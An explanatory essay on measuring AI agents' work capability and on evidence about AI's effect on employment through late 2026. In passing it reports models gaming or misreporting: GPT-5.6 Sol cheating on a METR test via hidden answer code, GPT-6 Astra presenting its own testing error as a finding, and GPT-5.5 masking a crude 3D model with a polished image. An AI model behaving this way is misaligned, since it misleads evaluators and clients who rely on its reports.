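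Models can also pass these tests by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model found hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. Its time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators counted those attempts, which an employer would be unlikely to accept as finished work.

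The measure also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This works fairly well for software, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the freelance projects. Models needed only minutes to finish digital art that would take a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. So the week-long horizon cannot be applied to the work of architects or video editors.

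### How small errors add up

A 50% success rate is useful for comparing models, but few employers would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. High reliability is difficult over a long piece of work because a mistake at one step can ruin the rest. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *r*, and one uncorrected error spoils the result, then:

*chance of success = r^n*

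| Reliability of each step | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

If one wrong step is enough to fail a job, a model that gets 98% of individual steps right fails at a third of twenty-step jobs. Someone who tested the steps separately would think it almost ready to work alone.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to METR's results. If a model has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one time horizon. The model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. With a time horizon of 40 hours, it would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 13 hours but 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35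 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly fits the first ratio, with an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes.

Both calculations leave out error correction. If a model with 98% reliability at each step notices and fixes four out of five of its errors, its error rate falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and its chance of completing twenty steps rises from 67% to 92%. But if it also wrongly changes 1% of its correct steps while checking, that chance falls to 76%.

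*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes evidence for both effects. Asking models to reconsider their answers can lead them to change correct ones to wrong ones, and in some experiments early errors made later errors more likely. But Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate even after a hundred turns when it reasoned before answering. The Center for AI Safety improved its results by having a second agent criticise each freelance project as a demanding client would, and sending the work back until the critic accepted it.

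An AI agent does not need to be perfect to replace an employee, because people also make mistakes at individual steps and offices have many procedures for catching them.

### Context, learning and responsibility

Employees know a great deal that isn't in any written brief. Kwa and colleagues found that outside programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to resolve the same issues. A model that matches a capable outsider may therefore be far less useful than the current employee, unless the firm can give the model the missing knowledge.

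Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving models its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues call that "still a failed task" because they would have rejected or revised every piece if a colleague had submitted it.

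Some of the failures came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models. A researcher with some experience would probably have been suspicious of so many blank answers. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but drew a cluttered chart. A designer would have seen that it was hard to read.

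Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in a single attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. This is what one would expect gradual automation to look like inside a firm, with people handing over a task once the machine is good enough and keeping the rest of the job. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

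Other evidence also suggests that models' judgement lags behind their technical skill. In June METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 could solve software problems that none of the public models METR had tested before could, but that it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model's successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. However, most jobs are less demanding than AI research.

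Tests of single projects also give a model no chance to improve over months, and Patel considers that ability the main thing models lack. A simulation called ORGWorld is somewhat closer to ordinary employment, with nine-hour workdays in which models' responsibilities change and they have to follow an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. Human employees have bad days too, but they usually remember the next day what went wrong.

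Someone also has to be accountable for the work. For the bathroom project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface detail. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. A freelancer who did this would risk a refund and a bad review, which gives clients some reason to trust a freelancer's work without inspecting every file.

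Automated checking is not yet a good substitute for that trust. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about the overall success of earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones, partly because it used the software needed to inspect their work poorly.

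### What robots could do in 2026

None of these tests involves physical work, so even a perfect score would not show whether a machine could replace a plumber. As of 2026, robots work reliably mainly in places arranged for them, such as factories and warehouses. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. A few human-shaped robots do similarly repetitive work. Agility Robotics reported in November 2025 that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 boxes at a warehouse in Georgia. Driverless taxis come closest to an exception, because they run on public roads.

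General-purpose models are getting better at controlling robots. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions substantial progress on robotics tests. In one of these, RoboDojo Sim, a model controls two simulated robot arms. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8% in Anthropic's tests, but warns against treating skill in a simulation as evidence of a fleet of working robots. A real arm wears out, and its surroundings contain people and pets.

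A long series of dependent steps is harder for AI to complete in physical work because many mistakes can't be undone. If a dishwasher load contains thirty dishes, a robot that handles each dish safely 99% of the time would have an accident in about one load in four, and it couldn't restore a broken plate the way a program can restore a deleted paragraph. Cleaners, electricians and care workers also move between homes that haven't been rearranged for a machine. AI may therefore be unable to do their jobs for years after it can do most office work.

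### Why one date fits many occupations badly

Jobs become possible to automate at different times if the abilities they depend on arrive at different times. Suppose AI can already write reliable product descriptions in 2026, learns to operate animation software as well as a professional in 2028, learns an unfamiliar office job as quickly as a new employee in 2032, and can repair pipes in any house in 2038. Copywriters, animators, office managers and plumbers would then become replaceable in four different years. Someone who defines AGI by cognitive work might date it to 2032, but that date would be right only for the office managers. It would be six years too late for the copywriters and six years too early for the plumbers.

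This is a serious problem for job-loss forecasts based on a single AGI date. A single date also doesn't show the order in which occupations can be automated, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to train for.

The best counterargument is that a lack of the same few abilities may be keeping AI from doing many different jobs. Architects, jewellers and animators, for example, all use complicated software and have to notice when the result looks wrong. The Center for AI Safety considers operating such software one of the weakest skills of AI agents. A model that mastered it could improve at all three jobs in the same month. In the imaginary example, the 2032 date for office managers might also apply to recruiters, event planners and most other people who do varied work at a desk. The single date would then be a fairly good summary for a large part of the workforce.

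Jobs could also become automatable close together without a shared breakthrough, if reliability improved quickly enough. To finish a twenty-step job 95% of the time, a model can make errors on at most about 0.26% of steps. For a two-hundred-step job, the limit is a tenth of that. If error rates halve every year, the longer job becomes automatable a little over three years after the shorter one. If they halve every 3.6 months, as METR's latest doubling time implies under the half-life model, the gap is about a year.

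That pace comes from software, where a computer can check the answers and models can train on millions of examples. In the freelance projects, longer work was no harder for AI than shorter work, which suggests that AI's performance in other occupations depends on more than the number of steps. It seems most likely that a lot of desk work will become automatable within a fairly short period, and physical jobs over a much longer one. A predicted date for AGI could then be a useful rough guide to when desk work will become automatable, if AGI is defined by reliable work rather than test scores, but it would still be a poor guide for physical jobs.

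## What has happened to employment since general-purpose AI spread

If AI can automate desk work before most physical work, job losses should appear first in offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known warning of this in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

The one-year mark passed in May 2026. American unemployment was 4.2% that June, so the fastest version of the warning was wrong. Nobody can judge the five-year version until May 2030. About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies the official figures. At 10% unemployment there would be about 17 million, so the number would have to rise by roughly 250,000 a month until May 2030.

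No official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. A rough substitute is the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. That number fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the payroll records that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). To reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall about three times as fast as it has so far.

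Amodei's reasoning depends on AI being general. In a January 2026 essay he called it a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace people from less skilled work first and more skilled work later. If he is right, displaced workers cannot simply move to another kind of job. In May he sounded more hopeful, suggesting people would expand the 10% of a job that machines could not do. A month later he said lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

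### The American labour market in late 2026

The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Labor Department also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October, according to PBS News's *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

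Little about this stall suggests that AI caused it. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that private employers added 6,000 jobs while governments cut 12,000. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, and much of the work in these sectors is physical or face to face. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (CBS News, 2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

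Unemployment fell partly because people left the labour force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. Labour-force participation was 61.8% in November, compared with 62.6% at the start of 2025. Displaced workers giving up their job search would produce this pattern, but so would retirements and lower immigration. Even if all 1 million had stayed and failed to find work, unemployment would have been only about 4.6%. In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, noted that employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades. This makes it unlikely that many people in mid-career had given up looking for work.

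Employers are hiring slowly but laying off few people. In September they hired 5.4 million workers, or 3.4% of payrolls, and laid off 1.6 million, or 1%. In early November, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). One economist quoted by Rainey thinks hiring is weak because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But wages rose by only 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and a severe shortage of workers would normally push wages up faster.

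Companies' explanations for their layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effect. A firm might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better than blaming falling sales. Another might need fewer people because of AI but reduce its workforce without layoffs, by not replacing those who leave.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for effects that might not show up in national totals. They used monthly records from ADP, a payroll-processing company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that were in the data for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings of how much a language model could help with each occupation's tasks, and followed each age group separately.

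Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. If the exposed groups had kept pace, they would have reached 1.10 times their starting level instead of 0.89, so the shortfall is:

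*1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19%*

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

A shortfall of 19% does not mean that 19% of these jobs disappeared, because the gap also widens when young people take jobs in other occupations instead. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and then five from the exposed group become care workers instead of clerks. The same number of people have jobs, but the exposed group is now almost 10% smaller than the other. Some of this seems to have happened, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2%. It grew in every older age group.

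The best-known figure for the decline is 13%, which comes from the first version of the study, published in August 2025. By November, with data to September, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) estimated 16%. Both estimates came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, while the 19% is a simple comparison. The simple comparison gave 15% for July 2025, so the gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months, not the six points between 13% and 19%.

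The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs. Telephone companies also stopped hiring young operators when a city converted to dialling, but they dismissed many existing ones as well.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's published data on Claude use to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group, with no similar decline in the second. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of Claude to automate tasks was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds, and the association was weaker for older workers. Experienced workers also did better in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn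 through practice rather than from textbooks.

Other researchers have found similar drops in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain since 2022, according to the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Either could have reduced the hiring of young programmers even without AI.

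To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, using firms that had been in the data since 2018. They adjusted for other characteristics of the occupations.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
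| How often the work is remote | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates hardly affect this comparison, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software companies that had relied on cheap borrowing.

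Over-hiring by technology companies does not fully explain the gap either. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the gap, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. Exposed occupations in general did grow unusually fast during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, but that advantage had disappeared by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting earlier over-hiring, the decline should have stopped around then, but it continued for more than three years.

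Adjusting for education halves the gap, but this result is harder to interpret. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and graduates may have done badly in recent years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But AI may also be good at the things people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as a range. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap of 8 points could be due to chance.

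The sample may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, and the survey result is consistent with no gap. The two sources roughly agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration. So the evidence for a decline looks fairly strong for young people in typical office industries, but much weaker for the economy as a whole.

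In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause, and that they do not know whether the gap will grow, stabilise or shrink. Brynjolfsson told *The Washington Post* in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction". According to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, he considers an AI "job apocalypse" unlikely but expects AI to affect entry-level jobs, while senior programmers remain in demand.

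A month earlier, the Stanford laboratory he directs had organised an open letter warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could displace workers on a large scale. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The letter is compatible with employment data that show little disruption, because it concerns what much more capable systems might do.

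### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

Exposure ratings apply to occupations, so they cannot show whether the firms hiring fewer young people are the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) could check this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including accountants, journalists, software developers and customer support specialists. Statistics Denmark then linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024.

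The Danish study compared changes among people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes among similar ones that had not. For example, if earnings rose by 6% for adopters and 5% for the others, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. Both groups faced the same interest rates and national economy, so these conditions were unlikely to create or hide a difference between them.

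The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out effects larger than 2%. They found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found in America. But workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots did not cause the decline, since they hired, dismissed and employed young people at much the same rate as other workplaces.

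Work did change inside the firms. At workplaces with active AI initiatives, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbots' output or writing rules for their use. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of the job. Some moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early decline, although it has some gaps. Some workers at non-adopting workplaces also used AI. About 40% had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to support it, though only 7% used them every day, compared with 28% at workplaces that offered encouragement, training and their own chatbot. A comparison between firms can also miss effects on the whole market. If an advertising agency with chatbots wins clients from one without them, the second agency may stop hiring juniors, and AI would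 have caused a decline at a firm that never adopted it. Firms can also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later.

The biggest limitation of the Danish result is its date. In December 2024, an accountant could ask a chatbot to explain a rule or draft a letter, but the agents that now finish software tasks lasting a working day or more did not exist. The result therefore provides little evidence about their effect on employment.

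### Wages and unemployment among exposed workers

Pay in the work most exposed to AI has risen while employment has fallen. If machines were simply replacing people, both should have fallen. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that employment had fallen by 1% since late 2022 in the tenth of American industries most exposed to AI, while total employment grew by about 2.5%. Average weekly wages in those industries rose by 8.5%, slightly more than the national 7.5%. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5% and wages rose by 16.7%.

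A firm's average wage can rise just because it stops hiring beginners. Suppose ten juniors earn $50,000 and ten seniors earn $100,000, for an average of $75,000. If four juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises to about $81,000, although nobody has had a pay rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at new employees and at people who stayed with the same firm, and still found only small differences in base pay.

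Davis also compared 205 occupations by their experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The median is 40%, but it is under 10% for fast-food cooks and over 100% for lawyers. Greater exposure to AI was associated with wage growth about 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations with no premium and about 0.2 points higher in those with a very high premium. Davis takes this as a sign that AI replaces textbook knowledge and makes experience more valuable. The differences are small, and the comparison does not rule out other causes such as interest rates.

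His colleagues at the Dallas Fed found that employment had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, but only among younger workers. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, concluded that AI had probably affected total unemployment only slightly.

Several other analyses found no effect on unemployment. On 14 October 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale University reported no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations had not clearly changed with AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). A study that finds no decline linked to AI does not need to rule out interest rates or over-hiring as causes. But it could miss a loss if something else, such as spending on AI itself, helped exposed workers at the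 same time.

Recent graduates should be among the first to suffer from any job losses caused by AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined their unemployment rate in June, July and August 2026. It did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. The comparisons with these groups make it unlikely that a general slump hid an effect. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Neither measure includes a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now works in a café, because that person has a job.

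McCrory reached a similar conclusion in July after 18 months of economic research at Anthropic. Workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude had not become more likely to be unemployed relative to other workers. He did not expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment a year later. He thinks this is because AI's abilities remain "stubbornly jagged". Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's O\*NET database, and people who know a subject well get better results and recover more easily when the model makes a mistake.

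McCrory's forecast conflicts with the most alarming version of his chief executive's warning, which suggests he was not simply repeating the company's position. Claude does not handle every task in any job, but this offers limited reassurance because firms can cut jobs after automating only a third of the work if customers have little use for more of the product.

### Why the results are compatible

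Unemployment can be low despite a large fall in the hiring of young office workers, because they are a small group. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 hold fewer than 10% of jobs, and in 2022 about 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A 19% shortfall in those exposed jobs amounts to only about 1% of all jobs in the sample. Many of the people affected also found other work.

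The studies also count different things. Official unemployment figures usually classify people by their last occupation. Someone who never got a first job as a programmer is therefore not counted as an unemployed programmer, and McCrory's comparison of exposed and less exposed workers would probably miss that person. Davis's wage data also omit that person, because only people with jobs have wages.

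Denmark and America could also have had different experiences, or AI's effect could have begun after the Danish records ended. The simplest explanation is that something other than chatbots started the decline in young people's hiring, and AI may have contributed more as it improved. The American gap kept growing into 2026, which fits this explanation, but nobody has yet repeated the Danish comparison of firms with data from after capable AI agents arrived.

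### Goldman's forecast and the next recession

Goldman Sachs expects the larger job losses to come later. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated in October 2026 that up to 9% of workers could be "displaced during the AI transition", and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. The estimate assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15% in the United States and other developed economies.

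The estimate was 6% to 7% in August 2025, within a range of 3% to 14%. It already assumed the same productivity gain, so Briggs did not raise it to 9% by assuming that AI would make workers more productive than he had thought. In June 2026 he described the 9% as about 15 million workers over a decade and said they would be "reallocated to new positions" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The new note calls them displaced. Both descriptions could apply to someone who loses one job and finds another, so the forecast does not mean that one worker in eleven will be permanently unemployed.

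If 15 million workers were displaced evenly over ten years, 125,000 would lose their jobs each month, about 8% of the layoffs in an ordinary month. The labour market might absorb that without much trouble. If half of them lost their jobs during a two-year recession, more than 300,000 would be laid off each month, when few firms were hiring.

Briggs thinks something like this is likely. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew, then fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

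One explanation is that firms have little reason to reorganise while business is good. A company with plenty of orders needs its staff, and dismissing people costs money and damages goodwill. When sales fall, it has to cut staff anyway, and it can remove the jobs that software has already made less necessary. If this is right, AI could become able to do a job in 2026, but the job could last until a recession in 2030.

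This pattern is less conclusive than it looks. There were only a few recessions, and a pandemic caused the one in 2020. Factories and offices also lose routine jobs in a recession because customers buy less, so some of the decline may have nothing to do with automation. The argument is also hard to refute in good times, because it implies that little will change then.

In its outlook for 2027, Goldman expects another year of slow hiring and few layoffs, with larger effects from AI after that. It does not forecast a recession in 2027.

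### What separates the three views

Each of the three views of job loss implies that some outcomes are more likely than others for 2023 to 2026, but none gives a precise forecast.

| View | What one would expect by late 2026 | Observations that fit | Observations that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement comes well before general AI | Falling employment where AI automates tasks | Fewer young workers in those occupations | Low unemployment, few layoffs |
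| Displacement waits for general AI | Few losses, and stable or rising pay for people who do the remaining tasks | Steady employment and pay of experienced workers | Weak hiring of beginners, if AI caused it |
| Displacement is slow even after general AI | Few losses, even where AI is already capable | Little change at Danish firms that adopted chatbots | A gap for young workers that keeps growing, if AI caused it |

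The data count most clearly against the strong claim that task-specific products would already be displacing workers on a mass scale. The data on young workers give some support to the weaker claim that some occupations shrink early, as the data on translators did.

Low unemployment does not show which of the other two views is right. Firms would keep their staff if AI still lacked an ability that most jobs need, but also if AI had the necessary abilities and firms took years to reorganise. Critics of the predicted layoffs add a third possibility, that managers keep people for reasons unrelated to output. According to Lichtenberg, the political writer Richard Hanania suggests that managers want people to boss around and someone to share the blame.

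Firms that are furthest ahead with AI can help distinguish these explanations. A firm that has finished reorganising should need far fewer workers if only slow reorganisation protects them, but it should still need most of its staff if AI lacks an essential ability. The Danish results favour the second explanation for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, though most of those firms had probably not reorganised very deeply. New companies are a better test because they have no old routines to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI may have fewer and more senior employees. This suggests that AI can already take over some junior work and that older firms have yet to catch up, but these start-ups are few and their founders may choose products that suit AI.

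The next recession could provide a larger test. Firms would lay off some people in jobs exposed to AI, whether or not AI can do their work. If it can, employment in those jobs should stay low when sales recover, as happened with routine jobs after earlier recessions. Otherwise, firms will have to hire again.
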